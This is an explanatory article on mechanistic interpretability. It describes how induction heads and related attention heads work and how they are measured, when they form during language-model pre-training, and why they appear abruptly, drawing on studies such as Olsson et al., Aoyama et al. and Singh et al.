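# How induction heads and related attention heads form in pre-training, and how to trace them to training data

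## What is an induction head, and how is one recognised?

An induction head is an attention head that helps a transformer language model continue repeated text. If the name "Mira Okafor" appears in a passage and "Mira" appears again later, the head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Mira" and makes "Okafor" a more likely prediction. More generally, after the sequence A B … A, it raises the probability of B.

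The idea comes from two papers by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found induction heads in two-layer transformers and worked out how they operate, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked these heads through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and gave the definition that later studies adopted. Ordinary attention heads learn the behaviour early in training without anyone building it in, which makes induction heads a convenient case for studying how training produces a mechanism.

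### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At every position, a model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

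The model keeps a vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because a layer can influence a later one only by adding something to the stream that the later layer reads. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so different layers can write to different parts of it without interfering with each other.

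Most transformers alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process each position on its own. Moving information from one position to another is the work of the attention heads, several of which run side by side in each attention layer. If *x*ⱼ stands for the residual stream at position *j*, a head adds the following to the stream at position *i*:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

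The number *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of position *i*'s attention that goes to position *j*. The shares for each *i* add up to 1, and no position can attend to a later one. The head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position it can attend to, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and applies softmax to get the shares. The query and key matrices therefore determine where the head attends, while the value and output matrices, *W*_V and *W*_O, determine what information it moves and in what form.

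Elhage and colleagues call these two halves the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. The two circuits have separate parameters, and one can study either while holding the other fixed. In an induction head, the query-key circuit has to pick out the token after the earlier A, and the output-value circuit has to raise the logit of whatever token is there.

### From A B … A to B, step by step

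In the sequence A B C D A, the tokens occupy positions 1 to 5. At position 5, the model has to predict the token at position 6.

At the start, the residual stream at position 2 encodes B but nothing about its neighbours. In an early layer, a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it, copies the identity of A from position 1 into the stream at position 2. It does the same everywhere else, so position 3 receives the identity of B, position 4 that of C, and position 5 that of D. Different parts of the vector at position 2 now encode that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

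The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, it forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys mainly from the records that the previous-token head left behind, rather than from the tokens at those positions. Only position 2 has a record of A, so its key matches the query and softmax puts most of the attention there. The output-value circuit then reads the token at position 2, which is B, and raises the logit of B at position 5. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence of one head's keys on another head's output K-composition. When the text had no earlier A, the induction heads in their model attended to the first token and contributed almost nothing.

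The procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works even on pairs that never occurred together in the training data, unlike a memorised table of which word tends to follow which.

Induction needs two layers because of the first step. An attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions, and in the first layer the vector at position 2 contains no information about A. A head in that layer therefore cannot distinguish a B that followed A from any other B. One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, given the statistics of the training data. Elhage and colleagues were able to identify the resulting errors from the weights. For example, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay".

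Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models each head could blend the key at a position with the key of the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a learned number, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. This gives every head the previous token's identity without an extra layer, and with it one-layer models acquired the ability they otherwise lack, so depth itself is not the requirement. In theory, one layer can also do the task if the model's hidden dimension grows exponentially, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) mention in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. For ordinary transformers, two layers remain the minimum.

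In a small enough model, the mechanism is visible in the weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs, to give the label of an item after a list of item-label pairs. They rewrote its weight matrices so that each row and column stood for one token or position. The first layer's query-key matrix had large entries just off the diagonal, pairing each position with the one before it. In the second layer, the large entries linked the current token to the token that the first layer had retrieved, and the output matrix passed on the token that the second layer retrieved. The remaining entries were mostly noise.

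Larger models are less tidy, and the original example also turned out to be less tidy than it first appeared. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the software behind their diagram of connections between heads. The corrected diagram kept the link to the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a replication printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research estimated how much the simple description covers. He replaced the attention of each head in a two-layer model with an idealised rule and measured how much of the damage from removing the head the rule repaired. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact A B … A matches (and to the first token) recovered about 65%, and letting the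 rule match on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

A different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and retrieves that occurrence's position. The induction head then attends to the next position. This mechanism works only in models that add positional information to the residual stream. "Induction head" is therefore best read as the name of a behaviour, which is usually implemented with a previous-token head. Researchers' tests for induction heads measure this behaviour.

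### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as an attention head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head could often attend to the right token just by attending to plausible continuations.

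The prefix-matching score measures the attention half. Take *n* random tokens, write them out twice, and average the attention that the head pays to the correct target from each position in the second copy. In the form that Aoyama and colleagues use:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\; i-(n-1)}$$

The token at position *i* also appears *n* places back, so the token after that earlier copy is *n* − 1 places back. With *n* = 3 and the tokens K M T K M T, the calculation might go as follows (the attention values are invented).

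| Current position | Token | Earlier occurrence | Target | Attention on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | K | position 1 | position 2 (M) | 0.9 |
| 5 | M | position 2 | position 3 (T) | 0.8 |
| 6 | T | position 3 | position 4 (K) | 0.7 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. A perfect previous-token head would score 0 on the same sequence, because it attends from position 4 to 3, from 5 to 4 and from 6 to 5, none of which is a target. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions would score (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) / 3, or about 0.21, which is too high for a head with no particular attention pattern. Longer sequences fix this, and with the usual 50 tokens an even spread scores about 0.014.

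Induction scores are continuous, so the cut-off for calling a head an induction head is a choice. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, averaged scores over 1,000 random sequences and counted the top 2% of heads in each model as induction heads. Under that rule every model has some induction heads, however weak their scores, so it helps to look at the scores as well as the count.

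### Why a matching pattern is not enough

A high prefix-matching score shows where a head attends, but not whether it copies the token it attends to. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues describe one head that scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, and another, active in translation, that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. In their larger models they also found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which attended to the right token but made it less likely. These heads do not meet the definition of an induction head, though a search by attention pattern alone would have included them.

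Logit attribution covers the copying half. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can take a single head's contribution to it and pass that directly through the model's last step, the unembedding matrix *U* that converts the stream into logits:

$$C = (z\, W_O)\, U$$

Here *z* is the head's attention-weighted mix of value vectors, and *C* contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. Aoyama and colleagues centre these numbers, keep the positive ones, and compare the correct next token's number with those of the other tokens in the test sequence. A head scores well if it attends to B and raises B's number above the rest.

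The measure includes only the head's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. Olsson and colleagues suspect that this limitation affects the result for the translation head, whose output probably needs further processing before it becomes a French or German word. The measure misses even more of what a previous-token head contributes, because that head may have almost no direct effect on the logit of B even though the induction head needs it to find B.

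Researchers ablate a head, or disable it, to see what depends on it. The result depends partly on the method they use. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This is simple, but it may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, which may cause some of the damage. Mean ablation, which Yin and Steinhardt prefer, replaces the head's output with its average over many texts.

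Olsson and colleagues mostly used a third variant. They ran the model once and stored every head's attention pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all other heads using their stored patterns. This measures the head's effect on the information that later heads carry, but not its effect on where they attend. The method therefore understates the importance of a previous-token head, which mainly affects where another head attends.

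"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports ablations that trace almost all of the improvement from longer context to induction heads in small models without MLPs. I would put real weight on that result, but much less on its extension to larger models, for which the paper has no ablations. Even in small models with MLPs, the paper calls the evidence only suggestive. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP that relied on the head's usual output level, even if the head played no meaningful role there. Ablation can also make important heads seem dispensable, because when two heads do the same work, disabling either one may change little.

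### Two measures of in-context learning

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from the claim that they account for in-context learning, a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without changing its parameters. "In-context learning" refers to two similar-sounding measurements, and several later disputes depend on the difference between them.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on. They compared the average loss on the 500th token of a text with the average loss on the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and subtract in the order that makes a larger number better:

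$$\text{token-loss difference} = \text{loss at token } 50 - \text{loss at token } 500$$

Once induction heads had formed, the value was about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The probability of the correct token was therefore about one and a half times as high at the late position as at the early one, on geometric average. The large model predicts better at both positions, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens, and any lead it already has by token 50 cancels out in the subtraction.

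By in-context learning, most people mean few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly when the prompt shows several examples of a task, such as words with their translations, and ends with a new input. Yin and Steinhardt used ten examples per prompt and 19 tasks. The correct answer does not appear among the examples, so a head that only copies tokens verbatim cannot supply it. Another measure is how much a model's predictions improve late in a long document. Long documents often repeat names and phrases, and a model can improve its late predictions a good deal by copying them without having learned any task. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads in twelve models, the two measures were affected by different heads. A claim that induction heads "drive in-context learning" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

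### Related heads

Research on induction heads also describes several other kinds of attention head, some of which are part of the same circuit as induction heads. Many of their names come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the book to", where the answer is "Anna".

Duplicate-token heads attend from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, here from the second "Tom" to the first, and signal that the name has already appeared. An induction head instead attends to the token just after the earlier occurrence, though some induction heads in this circuit supply the same signal through a different mechanism. Name-mover heads copy a name from the prompt to the output, and other heads shift their attention away from the repeated name, so they copy "Anna".

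Backup heads normally contribute little to the answer, but they partly compensate when the name-mover heads are disabled. Ablation can therefore understate a head's role, since the model may still perform well after the removal of a head it normally uses.

Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a token that already appears in the text and that the model is about to predict. The closest heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* are the negative name-mover heads, which lower the probability of the answer that the name-mover heads make more likely. The paper's guess is that the negative heads keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

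In few-shot prompts, a function vector head's output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite", rather than any particular word. Yin and Steinhardt find these heads using an earlier method. They record a head's average output on prompts with correct examples, insert it into prompts whose example answers they have shuffled, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

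## When in pre-training do induction heads appear?

Induction heads appear abruptly and early, usually within the first few billion tokens of a training run that may last for hundreds of billions. Olsson and colleagues found that the prefix-matching scores of some heads rise sharply within a narrow window. The token-loss difference rises in the same window, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stays there for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change.

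The change is large enough to show in the loss curve as a bump, where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. The rest of the curve flattens steadily. Most abilities that a model acquires, such as arithmetic, would not visibly change the loss, because it is averaged over many thousands of tokens. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, have no bump, and their token-loss difference stays small.

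Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after this window of training. Afterwards the model was better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which the paragraph repeats. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", and a model that has just learned to copy would predict "Dursley" again.

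Later papers differ on when Olsson and colleagues saw the change, probably because the original paper contains two ranges. Its main argument uses a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For the small models, which have one to six layers, it reports the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, the range that Aoyama and colleagues quote. The lower range is better measured because the small models have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens. The larger models have only about 15 snapshots each, at steps that double every time. One falls at 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so dates for these models are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

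The training schedule may also have affected when the phase change happened. In the small models, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the 1-to-3-billion-token range. The schedule cannot explain why the phase change happened at all, because one-layer models trained in the same way did not have one.

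### A formula for the date

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the training settings alone can predict when induction heads appear. They varied the batch size *B*, the number of sequences a model reads before each update, and the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each sequence. Most of their models were two-layer GPT-2-style transformers with 50 million parameters. They also trained versions with 125 and 350 million parameters, all on one billion tokens of English web text. They then added six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family described below. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads, which left 35 models for the fit.

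For each model they plotted the best prefix-matching score over training and fitted three straight segments to it: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. They took the point where the rise begins as the date of emergence. A regression on the logarithms then gave the number of updates *U* and the number of tokens *N* at that point:

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = T\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

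When a model reads more text per update, induction heads appear after fewer updates but more text in total. According to the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%, so a token count such as "2 billion" does not transfer from one training run to another. The share of sequences that contain a repeated pair of tokens affected how steep the rise was, but had no significant effect on when it began.

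Aoyama and colleagues ran six of their configurations with three random seeds each. They appear to report the average formation times as base-10 logarithms, which the table below converts back into updates and tokens.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates, by the formula | Updates, observed | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
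| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The results vary little between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most about 16% in any row. The formula's predictions are less accurate, with an error of more than a third in one row, but the fit is still reasonable given that the observed times differ by a factor of 25. The exponents are less certain, since fitting the same formula to these six configurations alone gives an average batch exponent of −0.47 for the number of updates, instead of −0.37.

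Across all 35 models, predicted and observed token counts correlate at *r* = .986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the product *B* × *C*, which varies by a factor of about 4,000 between models. In cross-validation, which is a fairer test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models at a time and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in that number.

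Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads appeared (*p* = .97). This is the most surprising part of the result, since larger models learn most things from fewer examples. But the confidence interval allows the timing to differ between the smallest and largest models by a factor of up to about 1.9 in either direction. Every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model, and the larger Pythia models have lower learning rates, so a slow-down from the learning rate could partly cancel out a speed-up from size.

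The formula also does badly on the models that started this line of research. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, with contexts of 8,192 tokens. For those settings the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, but they observed the change at 1 to 3 billion. Their contexts were four times as long as the longest in the fit, their learning rate rose much more slowly, and they dated the change differently. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

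### Step 390, or step 1,000?

Pythia makes a good worked example, because much of the evidence about how heads develop comes from it. Its batch size is 1,024 and its context size is 2,048, so each update covers 2,097,152 tokens. The formula gives:

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 1024^{0.63} \times 2048^{0.38} \approx 574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens}$$

Dividing by the tokens per update gives step 390. The unrounded coefficients give about step 410, and the average coefficients from the three-seed repeat give about step 330, so the formula can't support an estimate more precise than "around step 400". This estimate is also not an independent prediction, because six Pythia models were among the 35 used to fit the formula.

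Other accounts say induction heads appear later. The range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would correspond to steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. Some of this difference comes from batch and context sizes, and some from what researchers date. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) dates a head from the first checkpoint at which its attention to the correct target exceeds 50 times its attention to other positions. Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise, while a phase-change window covers the whole rise.

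Suppose that the best head in a Pythia model has these prefix-matching scores (the values are invented):

| Step | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Different definitions give different formation dates for the same head in the same training run. The onset is at about step 310, where a line through the scores at steps 512 and 1,000 meets the flat starting level of 0.02. The first checkpoint with a score above 0.5 is step 1,000, though interpolating between checkpoints puts the crossing at about step 730. The rise ends somewhere around step 1,000 to 2,000.

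The estimated onset also depends on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues also tracked how often the model's top prediction on a repeated random sequence is correct. This accuracy rises later than the prefix-matching score, because the right token can climb from near the bottom of the ranking to second place without raising accuracy. Their fit for accuracy puts the onset in Pythia at about step 450.

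### Which open models can show it

Seeing induction heads form requires checkpoints from the first billion or so tokens of training, which few developers publish. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a family of models for research on training, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a version without near-duplicates. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

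This schedule has many checkpoints in the first few hundred steps but few while induction heads are forming. The predicted onset falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, or 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens. The next checkpoint is at step 1,000, after another billion tokens. If the rise begins near step 400, much of it probably happens between steps 512 and 1,000, where there are no checkpoints. Pythia can therefore show that the heads form between about 0.5 and 2 billion tokens, but not the shape of the rise, and it can only roughly show which of two heads formed first. Slower developments, such as the later rise of function vector heads, are much easier to follow because they happen when the checkpoints are evenly spaced.

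The gap between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 also makes it harder to tell whether model size affects when induction heads form in Pythia. The heads could form a couple of hundred steps apart in models of two sizes, and the models could still look much the same at both checkpoints. Fitting straight segments to the scores gives an estimated step between checkpoints, but the estimate assumes that the score rises in a straight line.

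All Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, and Biderman and colleagues provide tools for rebuilding each batch. Researchers can therefore list exactly what a model was trained on between steps 256 and 512, which helps trace a head to its training data. But because the models share one data order, agreement between sizes is weak evidence about whether a different order would have changed when induction heads appeared. The PolyPythia reruns, which repeat the training of smaller Pythia models with other random seeds, are better suited to that question.

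The published checkpoints of OLMo and OLMoE, two other open model families, start too late to show when induction heads begin to form. According to Xu, the first checkpoint of OLMo 1B comes after 2 billion tokens, and that of the 1B-class OLMoE model after 20 billion. (Aoyama and colleagues give 4 billion for OLMo, probably for a different model in the family.) OLMo 1B is trained on about as many tokens per update as Pythia, so its induction heads have probably begun to form before the first checkpoint. Xu dates the induction circuit in OLMoE to 20 billion tokens, but that is the model's first checkpoint, so the circuit could have formed earlier.

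Other model families besides Pythia have early enough checkpoints, although Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only one available. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) used GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with checkpoints at steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,000. It also used a 160-million-parameter model called Parc-Pythia, with checkpoints at steps 320, 640, 1,280 and 2,560. The study concerns the probabilities these models assign to words, not attention heads, but the same checkpoints would suit a search for induction heads.

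In early Pythia checkpoints, some attention values are too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, and Xu found that this makes the ratios used to classify heads undefined. Xu ran the Pythia models in 32-bit precision, as did Michaelov and colleagues.

### Earlier heads and the final loss

Aoyama and colleagues found that models that form induction heads sooner end up better, but only up to a point. They compared models after the same one billion tokens of training, and fed the test text to all of them in chunks of 64 tokens so that those trained on longer contexts had no advantage. With the context size fixed at 1,024, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads form after fewer updates and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the loss rose again. The heads kept forming earlier up to a batch size of 128, after which the onset hardly changed. Varying the context size at a fixed batch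 size of 128 gave a similar V-shaped curve.

Their explanation is the critical batch size, the point beyond which a larger batch barely improves the direction of each update. On a fixed budget of tokens, larger batches mean fewer updates, and past that point the model loses more from having fewer updates than it gains from better ones. This seems right, and the numbers in the earlier table make it clearer, since heads can form after fewer updates but much later in the training run. With one billion tokens and a context size of 1,024, a batch size of 512 gives only about 1,900 updates, and the heads begin to form after 810, more than 40% of the way through the run. A batch size of 16 gives about 61,000 updates, and the heads begin to form after 5% of them.

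Batch size affects both when induction heads form and the loss, so the experiment does not show that early heads harm a model or that late ones help it. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models that form induction heads at different times end up with different abilities.

### Why longer contexts can also delay the heads

In other experiments, larger contexts had the opposite effect and delayed learning. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained models on sequences of random vectors in which only one vector determines the answer. Attention starts out spread evenly, so the relevant vector gets a smaller share in a longer sequence, and the model learns from that vector more slowly. In their simplified model, the time before any real improvement grew almost in proportion to sequence length. In a two-layer transformer, doubling the length made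 this wait about 1.7 times as long. They also tested associative recall, a task in which a model has to use pairs of items given earlier in the sequence, and which an induction head can solve. This ability also emerged later when the context contained more pairs.

Aoyama and colleagues reconcile the two results by separating three effects of a longer context. The first two are that the model sees more tokens per update and, in natural text, more repeated pairs of tokens within each context. Both make induction easier to learn. The third is that retrieval becomes harder, because the right token is further away and among more candidates. They argue that the first two effects dominate in ordinary language modelling, whereas associative recall isolates the third.

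Zucchet and colleagues also found that repeating the relevant vector within a sequence shortened the wait almost in proportion to the number of repeats, which fits this account. In their simplified model, doubling both a sequence's length and its number of repeats therefore makes it no harder to learn from. Natural text resembles this case more than a list of unrelated pairs does, because longer passages reuse more of their words and phrases.

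The benefits of a longer context may run out, however. At a batch size of 16, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates before induction heads appeared by only about 11%, while the formula predicts 35%. At a batch size of 128, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the longest contexts, of up to 4,096 tokens, might even delay the heads. They are not sure that this delay is systematic or that harder retrieval causes it. If it does, the formula applies only to contexts where the gains from extra tokens and repetition outweigh the harder retrieval, and many current models train on far longer ones.

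## Why do induction heads form suddenly?

Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in small steps, so it is not obvious why induction heads form abruptly. The usual explanation is that an induction head depends on several parts that contribute little on their own. A record of the previous token does not help with induction until a later head uses it, and that head has nothing to match until the record exists. Training therefore improves each part slowly while the others are poor, and faster as they get better.

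### A toy model with two parts

Suppose that an ability depends on two parts with strengths *a* and *b*, and that the model performs well when the product *ab* is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − *ab*)² and very small steps, gradient descent changes the strengths at these rates:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1 - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1 - ab)$$

This is only an illustration, far simpler than any transformer. If both strengths start at 0.01, they develop as follows.

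| Time | *a* and *b* | *ab* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| 4.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.281 |
| 5.3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.018 |

By time 2.3, both parts are ten times as strong as at the start, but the loss has fallen by only 2%. Between times 4.1 and 5.3, it falls by 94%, although the data and step size haven't changed. Both parts grow exponentially from the beginning, but the loss barely falls until the product of their strengths is no longer tiny.

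The slow start comes from a saddle point at *a* = *b* = 0, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. A model that started exactly there would never leave. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 delays the drop in loss by 2.3 units of time but does not make it less steep.

If *b* is fixed at 1 from the start, *a* grows at the rate 1 − *a*. The loss then falls fastest at the beginning, and *a* reaches 0.81 by time 1.7. This removes the plateau, which suggests building one part into a real network to test whether the delay disappears.

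In the toy model, training long before the drop matters as much as training just before it. Skipping half a unit of training time at any point on the plateau delays the drop by the same amount. A sudden change therefore doesn't need a sudden cause in the data, which fits the later finding that influential examples occur evenly throughout training.

### Supplying one part at a time

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. Each character's label changed at random between sequences, so the model could not memorise it.

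The model soon learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy, and it stayed at that level for a long time. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They replaced chosen activations with ideal values at every step of training while the rest of the network learned. For example, they could make one first-layer head attend perfectly to the previous token from the start. Copying trained weights from another network worked less well, because each network stores the same information in different directions of the residual stream.

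| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Almost unchanged |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
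| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to an exponential fall |

From these results, Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts of the circuit delay one another's learning. The first layer must attend to the previous token and copy it forward, the second layer must match the current token to that copy, and the output must reproduce the label at the matching position. Earlier explanations focused on the first two parts and treated the third as easy. None of the clamps leaves only the previous-token step to learn, so the claim that this step would also develop smoothly is an inference.

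A third part makes the wait much longer. If the toy model has three strengths that all start at 0.01, their product reaches 0.25 at about time 99, instead of 4.1 with two strengths, and reaches 0.81 about one unit later. Singh and colleagues prove that the corresponding point in their own three-part toy model is a saddle. A small step of size ε away from it lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε³, compared with ε² for two parts.

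Another experiment supplied attention to the correct label at varying strengths. With a perfect attention pattern, the learning curve was smooth. As the pattern weakened, learning slowed, and the plateau and sudden drop returned. This gradual change is stronger evidence for the explanation than a single comparison would be.

Measurements on ordinary checkpoints can miss the difference between a part that forms smoothly and one that forms abruptly. When Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from a normal run and corrected the attention pattern only at test time, copying also seemed to emerge abruptly. In a normal run, copying improves only as fast as the other parts allow, so its curve includes their delay.

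Increasing the number of different characters or the number of labels delayed the overall drop, and clamping showed why. More characters slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not test this.

### Several heads share the work

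In the same model, all eight second-layer heads came to behave like induction heads to some degree. Accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest of these heads active, and about the same with only that head disabled. Disabling any other single head made almost no difference. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each could supply input to at least one of the strongest induction heads.

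The extra heads sped up learning, even though the finished model could do without most of them. Singh and colleagues trained the network again with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight. Every head learned the task, but later than the full network did.

The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network, but the second to emerge had been the third slowest alone. One possible reason is that later heads specialise in whatever the earlier ones still get wrong. Singh and colleagues tested this idea in several ways and got mixed results.

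### From thousands of weights to three numbers

The clamping experiments show which parts interact, but not why they develop in a particular order. Muşat and colleagues worked out the reason mathematically for a simplified version of their two-layer model. The model again has to give the label of an item after seeing a list of item-label pairs. Items, labels and positions are random vectors, each with *D* components. Each attention layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different kinds of information never overlap.

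This model has 28*D*² weights, or 114,688 if *D* is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can move them in only 19 independent directions, whatever the value of *D*. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the exact average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the item, label or position vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The gradient then has the same symmetry, so each block of a weight matrix is either zero or a combination of two fixed matrices. The whole model can therefore be described by 19 numbers, which the paper calls pseudo-parameters.

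Only three of them became large in training, and together they make up an induction head:

- α sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- β sets how strongly the final item attends to the label that has retrieved the same item.
- γ sets how strongly the output reproduces the label found in this way.

Muşat and colleagues then trained the model with only these three directions free to change. The induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly sooner, so the other 16 directions do not help to build the head in this model.

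The three numbers always grow in the order γ, β, α, the reverse of the order in which the finished model uses them. An untrained attention layer averages over everything in the context. That average contains the correct label, mixed with all the others, so passing it on lowers the loss slightly, and γ grows. The second layer can then lower the loss further by attending to the correct label. The untrained first layer provides a faint signal for this, because its average at each label covers only the tokens so far, so an item has more weight at its own label than at any later one. This signal is enough for β to grow. Once β and γ have grown, the gradient for α is strong, and the first layer quickly learns to attend to the preceding item.

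With more pairs in the context, each of these averages contains less of the right item or label. For *N* pairs, Muşat and colleagues prove that the times at which the numbers first reach ½ grow as follows:

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

The symbol Θ means that, for large *N*, the time lies between two constant multiples of the expression in brackets. The head is complete when α reaches ½, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time. Time here corresponds to the number of updates at a fixed learning rate, not to tokens.

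This theorem needs stronger assumptions than the reduction to 19 numbers. It assumes that only α, β and γ can change, that they start at zero, and that training follows the gradient continuously. All item, label and position vectors must be orthogonal, which requires *D* to be at least 2*N*. The model must always give the label of the last pair, but it still needs an induction head to do so because the position vectors are random and don't indicate which pair is last.

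The theorem covers only one effect of a longer context, which is that retrieval becomes harder. A longer context also brings more repetition, which, according to Aoyama and colleagues, helps to outweigh the harder retrieval in natural text. Muşat and colleagues suggest that words that occur in clusters shorten the effective context.

### When a simpler solution comes first

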